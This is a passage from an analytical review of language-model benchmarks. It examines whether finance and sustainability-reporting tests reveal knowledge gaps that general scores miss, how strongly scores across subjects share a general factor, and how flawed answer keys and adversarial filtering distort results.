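| Fin-R1 (finance-tuned) | 85.7% | 69.7% | 38.9% | 40.9% | 29.2% |

Stanishevskii and colleagues call the drop from the older tests to their own a "transfer gap". That drop may only reflect harder questions, so the differences between models are more informative. The last three models in the table are within a point of one another on company reports but 26 points apart on derivatives. The older tests alone would not have revealed this difference, but they are also about finance, so the result doesn't show that a general benchmark would have missed it.

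GPT-5.4 scored 14 points below GPT-5.2 at Level 1 and 19 points below it at Level 2, which is a reason for caution about the results. The model's settings or the form of its answers are more likely causes than missing knowledge, as with some of the low scores on ESGenius. The questions may also contain errors, since the team collected them from public websites and did not fully record where each came from.

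### National rules are a more convincing gap

The best evidence of missing knowledge comes from exams about one country's rules. *Financial Intelligence and Reasoning Evaluation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FIRE, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 professional exams. Five of the exams are international, including the CFA and FRM, and nine are Chinese.

| Model | CFA | FRM | Chinese actuaries' exam | Chinese accountants' exam | All 14 exams |
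|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 95.0% | 92.3% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 94.9% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6% | 82.0% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 79.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.8% | 85.9% | 91.2% | 54.9% | 68.9% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 87.6% | 83.5% | 88.8% | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| XuanYuan 4.0 (finance-tuned) | 92.5% | 92.6% | 93.2% | 91.9% | 92.2% |

On the CFA questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored within two points of Seed-OSS-36B, from the Chinese company ByteDance, but it scored 33 points lower on the Chinese accountants' exam. The most plausible explanation is that gpt-oss-120b knows much less than Seed-OSS-36B about Chinese accounting, tax and company law. Weak calculation is an unlikely cause, because gpt-oss-120b scored 91% on the Chinese actuaries' exam, and actuarial work is highly mathematical. If the actuaries' questions were also in Chinese,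 that score is evidence against a language problem too.

FIRE also contains 3,000 questions based on practical work in banking, insurance and other sectors. GPT-5.2 averaged 77.5% on these and Gemini 3.0 Pro 75.7%, which reverses their order on the exams. Two thirds of the practical questions are open-ended, and a specially trained model graded the answers on a five-point scale, so these averages are not comparable to percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. They therefore don't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that models master theory but struggle in practice.

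### Questions about company filings

In a well-known 2023 study, Islam and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo on FinanceBench, a set of questions they wrote about company filings, the reports that listed companies must submit to regulators. The model gave a wrong answer or refused to answer 81% of the time. It was working with a retrieval system, a program that searches the filings and passes on the passages it finds, so, as with ESGBench, some of the failures may have come from the search rather than from how the model read the filings.

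The reference answers may also be unreliable. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, tested their own models on FinanceBench and four similar datasets. Across the five datasets, an automatic grader found that the source documents supported the models' answers better than the reference answers. Because the grader made obvious mistakes, this result doesn't prove that the reference answers are wrong, but it is a reason to check them.

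Scores from 2026 on the older tests of company reports are far higher. Stanishevskii and colleagues report top scores of 83% on FinQA, 92% on ConvFinQA and 96% on TAT-QA. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4-Turbo, but these tests also make the task easier by supplying a short extract that contains the answer. The extracts average about 1,000 tokens in FinQA and 600 in TAT-QA.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, gave models full financial statements instead. Their test, FinIndices, supplies an average of about 16,000 tokens per question, including reports that the model doesn't need. Some questions require one figure, such as a company's operating expenses over the 12 months to June 2025. The model has to add the expenses for the first half of 2025 to those for all of 2024, then subtract those for the first half of 2024. Other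 questions require a table, with about eight values on average, that earns credit only if every value is correct.

The team ran each model with and without the relevant formula in the prompt:

| Model | One value, with formula | One value, without | Table, with formula | Table, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
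| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 62.4% | 48.2% | 26.5% | 12.5% |
| DianJin-R1-32B (finance-tuned) | 41.3% | 32.4% | 11.4% | 5.3% |

This comparison helps separate knowledge from calculation. Even with the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 20% of the single values wrong, mostly for reasons other than not knowing the formula. Without it, the model got another 15% wrong, and missing knowledge best explains these additional errors.

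The scoring rule exaggerates the effect on tables, which Tong and colleagues call a "collapse". Suppose every table has eight values, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 96%, the model will get all eight right in 72% of tables (0.96 to the eighth power). If it is 89%, the figure falls to 39%. This is only a rough guide, because errors within a real table tend to occur together, but a loss of about seven percentage points per value would be enough for a drop as large as Gemini's.

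Knowledge and calculation aren't fully separate either. One formula subtracts liabilities that bear no interest, and even a model given the formula has to know which items on a Chinese balance sheet those are. Some ratios have more than one accepted definition. For example, analysts may divide by the average of the opening and closing balances or by the closing balance alone. A model that isn't given the formula might choose a reasonable definition and still get no credit.

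### Finding errors in financial documents

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find mistakes in financial documents. The researchers took 973 documents, mostly in Chinese, and had GPT-4o insert three kinds of errors. General-knowledge errors include impossible dates such as 31 April. Financial-knowledge errors include writing "price-to-book ratio" where the text means "price-to-earnings ratio". Financial-reasoning errors include reporting growth of 10.9% in the text when the table below it shows 5.7%. Five experts then checked the errors, after which 4,123 remained.

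The researchers scored models by F1, which combines precision, the share of a model's error reports that are correct, and recall, the share of real errors that the model finds. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. It is high only when both are high, so a model can't get a good score by flagging every sentence. A report counted as correct only if the model identified both the right sentence and the right type of error.

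| | General knowledge | Financial knowledge | Financial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: precision | 39.2% | 43.2% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o: recall | 78.8% | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o: F1 | 52.3% | 47.4% | 38.0% |
| Human reviewers: precision | 83.3% | 85.0% | 84.6% |
| Human reviewers: recall | 60.6% | 44.7% | 44.0% |
| Human reviewers: F1 | 70.2% | 58.6% | 57.9% |

GPT-4o's F1 fell from 52.3% on general-knowledge errors to 38.0% on financial-reasoning errors because it raised so many false alarms. In one case, it flagged a mention of a company's report for the first quarter of 2025 as an impossible date. GPT-4o found more of the real errors than the human reviewers did in all three categories, so its lower F1 doesn't necessarily mean that it lacked financial knowledge.

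GPT-4o came closest to the humans in the category that depends most on financial knowledge. It trailed them by 11 points there, compared with 18 on general knowledge and 20 on financial reasoning. These results don't support the idea that financial knowledge was GPT-4o's main weakness, but the comparison is imperfect. GPT-4o may have had an advantage in finding errors it had written itself, and the human percentages appear to be based on only about 100 errors.

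Two other results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in using information. Qwen3-8B scored 40.0% overall when it reasoned before answering but only 17.4% when it didn't, although its stored knowledge was the same. Scores also fell as documents got longer. The best F1 was about 60% on industry research reports, which are short, and below 10% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest.

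OpenAI's models were tested in May 2025, and GPT-4o was the strongest of them. The results are weak evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would review a document.

### Does training on finance help?

Some developers fine-tune general models by training them further on financial text. If finance were a largely separate body of knowledge, fine-tuning should produce large gains on financial tests, and it should be hard for newer general models to match the fine-tuned models' scores.

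Newer general models often outscore models tuned for finance. On error detection, two finance-tuned models, Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1-7B, had F1 scores of 3.2% and 15.8%, far below the 40.0% of Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size. *RealFin* (2026) tested models on CFA and Chinese accounting questions, including versions with a necessary condition removed. It also found that general models did best overall and finance-tuned ones worst. One exception was the finance-tuned DianJin-R1-32B, which scored 88.3% on the English questions with missing conditions, close to the best score of 89.6%.

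These comparisons are unfair to fine-tuning because the finance-tuned models often started from older general models. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1-7B both started from Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 9.9% on error detection. DianJin-R1-7B scored six points higher than that, and Fin-R1 scored almost seven points lower. Fine-tuning can therefore help or hurt, but here it made less difference than moving to a newer generation of general models. This doesn't prove that general reasoning can replace financial knowledge, since newer general models may also have trained on more financial text.

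Caillaut and colleagues make a fairer comparison by testing three of their finance-tuned models against the general models they were built from. On 13 financial tests in English, the tuned versions did better in 23 of the 39 comparisons, worse in 12 and the same in 4. On the finance questions in MMLU, tuning raised Qwen3-32B's score by 6 points and Llama-3.1-70B's by 2, but didn't improve Gemma-3-12B's. All three lost 2 to 4 points on MMLU-Pro.

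XuanYuan 4.0 reportedly showed a larger gain across many exams. It scored 4.6 points higher on FIRE's exams than Seed-OSS-36B, which has the same base model. However, the same team built XuanYuan 4.0 and FIRE, and the two models also differ in their general training, so financial text may not account for the whole difference.

Other gains seem to come from practice at a task. He, Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on error-detection examples made in almost the same way as their test. Its F1 on the test rose from 43.2% to 53.9%, but its accuracy on separate multiple-choice finance questions fell from 73.9% to 73.1%. Tong and colleagues saw a similar pattern after training Qwen3.5-35B on worked solutions. Its score on single values without a formula rose by 8.5 points, while its scores on two tests of financial knowledge, CFinBench and FinEval, rose by less than one point each.

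Fine-tuning clearly did improve models' knowledge of financial acronyms. Caillaut and colleagues asked models what such acronyms stand for, a task that requires no calculation and hardly any reasoning. Their tuned models scored 5 to 10 points higher than the originals in English and 8 to 11 points higher in French. In English, the tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Llama (48%) slightly outscored the original 70-billion-parameter one (47%), but none of the tuned models got much more than half of the acronyms right. A model can score well on the CFA exams and still lack facts like these, or the rules covered by China's accounting exam.

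## How well do general scores predict domain scores?

Language models that are good at one subject tend to be good at nearly all of them, and this is the strongest evidence against hidden gaps. If the pattern had no exceptions, a model's general score would already show how it compares with other models in finance or sustainability reporting. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains that developers of human tests who say one person has less science literacy than another must show that the scores reflect science literacy and not mathematical ability or general intelligence. People who build an ESG benchmark must likewise show that its scores reflect ESG knowledge, which is harder the more closely those scores follow general ones.

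### From a table of scores to a general factor

Most of the evidence comes from factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to study human intelligence. It starts from a table with one row per model and one column per test. The analyst rescales each column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 1. A rescaled law score of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the average model on the law test, however hard that test is.

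The next step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. Suppose that law and accounting have a correlation of 0.72, law and chemistry 0.63, and accounting and chemistry 0.56. One possible explanation is that each model has a single level of general ability, which every test reflects to some degree:

rescaled score = loading × general ability + remainder

A test's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on general ability. The remainder is everything else that affects the scores, including knowledge of that one subject and luck. If the remainders of different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for law, 0.8 for accounting and 0.7 for chemistry fit the example exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for law and accounting, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for law and chemistry, and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for accounting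 and chemistry.

The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, which average 65%, so researchers would report that one factor explains 65% of the variance.

With more than three tests, a single factor rarely reproduces every correlation exactly, so a program computes the loadings that come closest. If two tests still correlate after the analyst removes the factor, they have something else in common, such as a need for mathematics, and the analyst may add a second factor. Analysts commonly choose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those found in a table of random numbers of the same size.

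Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for the most variation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that this method doesn't allow for a remainder, so it counts quirks of a single test's format as ability. Percentages from the two methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

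According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of cognitive tests. The figures for language models are usually higher. But a large first component doesn't show why scores vary together. Developers tend to improve their models at everything at once by making them larger and training them on more text, and that alone would make scores vary together.

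### The subjects of MMLU

The largest analysis of knowledge by subject, *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, October 2026), studied the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions. It covered 56 of the 57 subjects, leaving out "miscellaneous" because its questions have too little in common. Across pairs of subjects, the correlation between models' scores ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916.

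The team also estimated each model's general ability and its ability in every subject, giving more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones. The table shows, for some subjects, how closely the ranking of models matched the general ranking.

| Subject | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| High school macroeconomics | 0.999 |
| Professional accounting | 0.995 |
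| Professional law | 0.993 |
| Business ethics | 0.977 |
| Econometrics | 0.968 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.901 |
| High school mathematics | 0.886 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

The figure was above 0.95 in 46 of the 56 subjects, including accounting, law and business ethics, which are the MMLU subjects closest to a sustainability analyst's work. Ranking these models by general score therefore gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accounting score.

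Part of this agreement comes from the method. Some subjects have fewer than 100 questions, so Xie and colleagues used data from the other subjects to stabilize their estimates. They penalized any departure from the general ranking, which pulls the subject rankings toward it. In professional psychology, the subject ranking and the general ranking ended up practically identical.

The raw correlations don't have this problem, but chance lowers them. Suppose two subjects test exactly the same ability with 100 questions each. A score near 50% has a standard error of up to 5 points. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, chance could account for up to 11% of the variance (25/225). Reliability, the share that reflects real differences between models, could then be as low as 89%, so the two subjects might correlate at only 0.89 despite testing the same ability. A median of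 0.916 is therefore close to the highest value that such short tests allow.

The subjects that depart from the general ranking are mostly in mathematics and physics. A single mathematical ability doesn't explain these exceptions, because college mathematics and abstract algebra depart in opposite directions on one of the main dimensions of difference. Guessing may play a part, since fewer than half of the models answered most of the abstract algebra questions correctly.

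Global facts is a more interesting exception for sustainability because its questions, like the ESGenius question about Fiji, are about world statistics. General ability predicts the ranking there much less well than in accounting, but this is weak evidence because Global facts has only about 100 questions.

When Xie and colleagues made all subjects share one ranking, 271 models fell more than 1,000 places compared with their preferred ranking. The differences between subjects therefore matter for some models, even though the correlations are high.

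About one question in five (2,589 in all) did not separate strong models from weak ones. On average, 17% of models answered these questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing, and stronger models did slightly worse than weaker ones. Questions with a wrong answer in the key or a very tempting wrong option would produce this pattern. Adversarial filtering tends to collect both kinds of question, so a filtered domain benchmark could have a low correlation with general scores even if it doesn't measure separate knowledge.

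The main weakness of the study is its sample. The data come from an archived leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and about 98% of the models are versions that users made by retraining or merging a small number of openly available models. Half of those with a recorded size are in the 7-billion-parameter range. Models made from the same original share most of its knowledge, so these 4,272 models provide much less independent evidence than 4,272 unrelated models would.

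Some of the models may also have been trained on MMLU's test questions. Seventeen of the top 20 models come from a group of accounts with nearly identical names, and users of the leaderboard had questioned their results. A model that had memorised the questions would do well in every subject, which would raise the correlations. All the subjects use the same four-option format, so skill with that format would also raise the correlations.

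### Other models and other tests

Kearns describes an earlier study in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) removed near-copies from a set of 3,862 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, leaving 591. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They had expected separate factors for abilities such as reasoning and specialised knowledge, as in a leading theory of human intelligence, but no statistical model of that kind fitted the data acceptably. Their average correlation is well below the median of 0.916 in MMLU, possibly because they removed near-copies, used different tests, or both.

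Newer models show a general factor too. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten current benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other tasks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. The loadings on this factor were 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, 0.825 for MMLU-Pro and 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam.

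By the product rule, the last two loadings imply a correlation of about 0.63 between MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Both are broad tests of academic knowledge, yet each predicts the other much less well than one MMLU subject predicts another. The difference in difficulty probably explains part of this. Strong models bunch near the top of MMLU-Pro and weak ones near the bottom of Humanity's Last Exam, so the relationship between the two scores isn't linear. A hard domain benchmark could correlate only modestly with an easy general one for the same reason.

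Haznitrama and colleagues also built three tests based on psychological tests for people. Across ten models, the average score on these three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks. But one part, which requires finding the missing picture in a pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09. Ten models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely, but the result suggests that general scores can predict the average of a set of tests well and one of its parts badly.

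The kind of task seems to matter more than the subject. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, compared the rankings of 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Six exam-question benchmarks, some in English and some in Chinese, fell into one group. Five had rank correlations above 0.7 with one another, and the sixth, based on China's university entrance exam, correlated less strongly with the others.

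Agreement was much weaker among some tests that supposedly measure the same ability. Three summarising tests fell into three different groups. SIQA, a test of common sense about social situations, had rank correlations of 0.2 and 0.06 with two other common-sense tests. Either these abilities are narrower than their names suggest, or some of the tests measure them poorly.

General exam scores probably predict how well a model answers multiple-choice finance questions better than they predict how well it finds errors in a bond prospectus. That difference wouldn't mean that finding the errors requires more financial knowledge.

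### Does the factor only reflect size and age?

Larger models and newer models tend to score higher on both general and domain benchmarks. If that fully explained the correlation between the two kinds of score, a general score would be little help in predicting how two models of the same size and age compare in a domain.

Kearns tested the effect of model size using 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The tasks include tracking a series of swaps between objects and detecting sarcasm, so they measure reasoning much more than knowledge of academic subjects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns fitted a curve predicting each task's scores from the number of parameters and compared only the variation the curve didn't explain.

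Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement but not most of it. However, parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because developers can also train a small model on far more text. The curve accounted for no more than about half of the variation on any task. Some of the remaining 0.48 may reflect the amount and quality of training rather than an ability common to the tasks.

In a standard factor analysis of the same data, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects model size. Kearns's own analysis includes model size and rescales the scores to stretch out differences near the guessing level and near 100%. It produced three factors instead of one large one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

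But the split was almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when Kearns rescaled the scores without adding size, so the rescaling seems to explain the change. The three factors could also correlate with one another, so a general factor may still lie behind them. The positive correlations between tasks are a more reliable finding than the 72% figure, which depends on how the analyst treats the scores.

Krakauer examined the effect of model age, using 39 major releases from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, and 19 models had results on all five main tests: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and a programming test (HumanEval). The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. When Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement over time from each test's scores, the figure fell to 77%. Models that scored well for their release date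 on one test usually did so on the others.

Krakauer also examined what remained after removing the first component. Seven of the ten pairs of tests were then negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had masked, but the negative average is mostly a result of the arithmetic. The component gives the five tests nearly equal weight, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to almost zero. A model that is above expectation on one test must be below expectation on others, and the average correlation will be close to −1/4 for any set of models.

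Correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are more informative. The correlation was still 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. Relative gaps would appear in patterns like these, but 19 models are too few to establish them firmly.

### A study that found no connection

*From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that narrow and broad abilities are disconnected in language models. The researchers gave six models 1,000 questions from the US bar exam, covering seven areas of law, and 240 puzzles about logic and probability. In one puzzle, the model must judge whether a man is more likely to be a professor or a professor who plays the piano. The correlations between legal scores and puzzle scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.29, and none was statistically significant.

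The analysis can't support that conclusion, because the team calculated a separate correlation within each model. Testing whether models that are better at law are also better at reasoning requires comparing different models. A correlation within one model could show, at most, whether its results on parts of the law test rise and fall with its results on the puzzles.

Each correlation is also based on very little data. The reported significance levels match a calculation with seven pairs of scores, the same as the number of areas of law. With seven pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test would have missed even a fairly strong relationship.

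The paper does print each model's average scores, which allow the right comparison:

| Model | Law | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 64.6 | 61.3 |
| Claude | 59.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama | 55.6 | 38.4 |
| Gemini | 41.7 | 34.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Mistral | 36.5 | 31.8 |

Across the six models, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.83. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just above 0 to 0.98, but the data point towards a general factor.

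### What a correlation of 0.95 leaves open

Even when general and domain scores are very highly correlated, a model's domain score can differ from the one predicted from its general score. If the correlation is r, the typical difference is √(1 − r²) standard deviations of the domain scores. For a correlation of 0.95, that is 0.31 standard deviations.

The table converts this into points, assuming that both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and that departures follow a bell curve. The last two columns give the chance that the model with the lower general score will do better in the domain.

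| Correlation | Typical departure | Chance of a reversal, models 2 points apart | Chance of a reversal, models 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 10.3 points | 46% | 31% |
| 0.916 | 6.0 points | 41% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 4.7 points | 39% | 8% |

A general score is a good guide for choosing between a strong model and a weak one. When two models' general scores are only two points apart, the scores predict which model will do better in a domain only a little better than chance, even at a correlation of 0.95. Buyers often face this closer choice because the models on their shortlist tend to have similar general scores.

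Some of these departures are due to chance rather than real differences in knowledge. A domain test of 100 questions has a standard error of 4 to 5 points for middling scores, so chance alone could produce nearly all of a typical departure of 4.7 points. A second set of questions from the same domain would help to identify the real differences, since only those should appear again.

Some departures from the predicted scores are far too large to be due to chance, such as the 33-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and Seed-OSS-36B on the Chinese accountants' exam. A correlation across thousands of models can be high despite a few cases like this. MMLU's accounting questions would not have revealed this gap if they mainly test American rules.

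Correlations also depend on how much the models in the sample differ. Suppose again that the correlation is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 15 points. If the sample is then limited to models with similar general scores, the standard deviation of those scores might fall to 3 points. If the typical departure is still 4.7 points, the correlation among the remaining models will be only about 0.52. It is lower because the general scores differ less, so the departures make up more of the variation in domain scores.

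This could account for the "fall" in Krakauer's title, which is a drop in the share of variation on four benchmarks that the first component explains. The share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models have begun to specialise as developers train some of them for long reasoning, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this.

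With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests are unrelated, and it usually accounts for much more. When Krakauer kept the older models in the sample and added new ones in order of release, the first component's share never fell below 90%. A narrower range of ability among the recent models would produce the same contrast without any increase in specialisation.

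### Gaps that all models share

Correlation can't detect a gap that is the same size in every model, because it doesn't change when every score falls by the same amount. Suppose three models score 90%, 70% and 50% on a general test and 85%, 65% and 45% on a domain test. The correlation between the two tests is 1. If every domain score fell by 20 points, the correlation would still be 1, because the average would also fall by 20 points and each model would be as far from it as before.

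The same is true of factor analysis, which removes each test's average in its first step. If every model scored 20 points lower on a test of sustainability reporting, the loadings and the percentage of variance explained would stay the same.

Predicting each model's domain score from its general score also fails to reveal a loss that all the models share. In the example, the formula was the general score minus 5 before the loss and is the general score minus 25 after it, because it is derived from models that all have the loss. Every model still scores exactly what the formula predicts, so none appears to have a relative gap.

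General and domain scores can correlate perfectly even when some models lose more points than others in the domain. If every model's domain score were half its general score, the strongest model would lose the most points, and the correlation would still be 1.

Language models could quite plausibly share a gap in sustainability reporting, where they have little text from which to learn new rules. Krakauer notes that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which may be one reason their scores rise and fall together. A high correlation between scores in different subjects is therefore no evidence against a shared gap, and may partly come from the same overlap in training text.

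Low scores from every model on a domain benchmark don't by themselves show a gap in the models' knowledge, because harder questions or a faulty answer key could lower the scores just as much. Scores from qualified professionals on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations. If competent sustainability analysts scored 90% without looking anything up and every leading model scored 65%, hard questions or a faulty key would be unlikely explanations. If the analysts also scored 65%, the models' scores would not suggest that they know less than the profession does.

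## When is a low score the fault of the test?

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5% on 100 problems from PHYBench, a physics benchmark, which suggests that it struggles with physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine the problems that the model had failed. After the team dropped 13 problems and changed the grading method, the model scored 90.2%. The team also audited five other physics benchmarks:

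| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 100 | 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 100 | 74 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100 | 82 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 | 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 | 54 |

The physicists reviewed 152 apparent failures on the first three tests. They attributed 148 to the test or its grader and four to the model.

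The rise on CMT-Benchmark is more convincing than the one on HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. For HLE-Physics, the team audited only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and the final set has 86 fewer questions. If the model had failed all 86, dropping them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%, so the rise is only as reliable as the experts' judgement that those questions were flawed. Auditing only failures also misses questions where the model's answer matched an incorrect answer key. For CMT-Benchmark, the team kept 49 of the 50 questions and used the same grader throughout, and the score still rose by 26 points after experts repaired 29 questions.

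### Keeping the questions that a model gets wrong

Adversarial filtering lowers scores without any change in what models know. Suppose that models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. B is right on 72 (90%) of the 80 questions that A gets right and on 8 of the 20 that A gets wrong. The test's makers then remove 60 of the questions that A got right, chosen at random, which lowers A's score to 50%. Of the 40 questions left, B on average gets 18 of the 20 that A got right and 8 of the 20 that A got wrong, for a score of 65%.

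A has lost 30 points and B has lost 15. Compared with an unfiltered general test, A would appear to have a relative gap and B to be the better model. B's loss depends on how much its mistakes overlap with A's. B would also have fallen to 50% if it had missed exactly the same questions as A, and would have stayed at 80% if its mistakes had been unrelated to A's.

Filtering also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key, as it may have done in ESGenius. If four of the original 100 questions have a wrong key and A answers all four correctly, its answers are marked wrong. The filter therefore keeps all four questions, and the share with a wrong key rises from 4% to 10%.

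Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models to filter four language tests, removing questions that the model found easy. On one test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Almost every model ranked several places lower on the tests it had been used to filter. Human annotators also agreed less on the remaining questions, so more of these questions may have been ambiguous or mislabelled.

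Newer benchmarks often filter questions with a panel of models, which spreads the effect across the panel. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) shows that a panel member's vote can never raise its own score. The vote matters only when the other members are exactly at the threshold, and then the filter keeps the question if the member fails it and removes it if the member passes. In simulations of random panels on MMLU using MMLU-Pro's rule, taking part lowered a model's score by 6.5 points on average in a panel of eight, but by only 1.0 point in a panel of 64.

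The effect can extend to models that didn't vote. On a programming benchmark, Li compared panels of eight models, four of them from one family, with more mixed panels. The family's other models scored 0.7 points lower, relative to similar models, when their family made up half the panel. Qwen Max was the only filter for ESGenius, so other Qwen models may have been at a larger disadvantage there.

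Li also examined the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept. Five of the eight filter models had usable results, and they scored 1.7 points lower on these questions than other systems of similar overall ability. Among these five and 70 unrelated systems, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random selections of the same size. Most of these changes involved weak systems whose scores fell to the guessing level on the harder questions. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than random selection would produce. A rank change on a filtered domain benchmark is therefore poor evidence of a gap if the models score close to chance.

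A larger panel reduces the penalty from a model's own vote, but in Li's simulations it didn't remove the penalty from the votes of related models. Benchmark developers could also choose questions with one group of models and test a different group. Publishing scores on the unfiltered pool would be even more informative, because the difference would show how far the filter lowered each model's score.

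### Wrong keys and unclear questions

If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that knows every answer will score 90%. Weaker models lose less. Suppose a model answers 50% of four-option questions correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other options. It loses 5 points on the questions with wrong keys but gains back 1.7 by matching some of those keys by chance, so it scores about 47%. A model that answers 95% correctly falls to about 86%. Wrong keys therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak models, which can make it look as if better models have stopped improving in that subject.

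The best-known audit of a general benchmark is by Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and the team estimated from the results that 6.49% of all the questions are flawed. Only 1.4% of all questions have a correct option that the key fails to mark. Unclear questions are more common (2.5%), and the other flaws are multiple correct answers (1.5%), no correct answer (0.6%) and unclear options (0.4%). The flaws are very unevenly spread:

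| Subject | Flawed questions out of 100 | Most common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | Wrong key (33) |
| College chemistry | 25 | Wrong key (21) |
| Professional law | 18 | Multiple correct answers (11) |
| Business ethics | 14 | Unclear question (14) |
| Global facts | 12 | Wrong key (5) |
| Professional accounting | 6 | No correct answer (5) |
| Econometrics | 3 | Unclear question (3) |

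In nine other subjects, the experts found no flaws. The law and accounting questions are based on American law and practice but don't mention this, and they may go out of date when the rules change.

A faulty answer key can create an apparent gap in one domain, as it did in virology. Ten leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on the subject, which would have looked like a serious weakness, but they scored between 86% and 93% on the 43 questions without flaws. Gema and colleagues also stress that the ranking changed, with one Llama model moving from 16th place to joint first. That result is weaker, because the ten models were within three questions of one another on those 43 questions.

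Statistics can help find bad questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions and flagged for inspection any question that all twelve missed and at least eight answered with the same wrong choice. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) flagged questions with an unusual pattern of right and wrong answers, for example because strong models failed them more often than weak ones. Across nine benchmarks, expert reviewers confirmed up to 84% of the flags.

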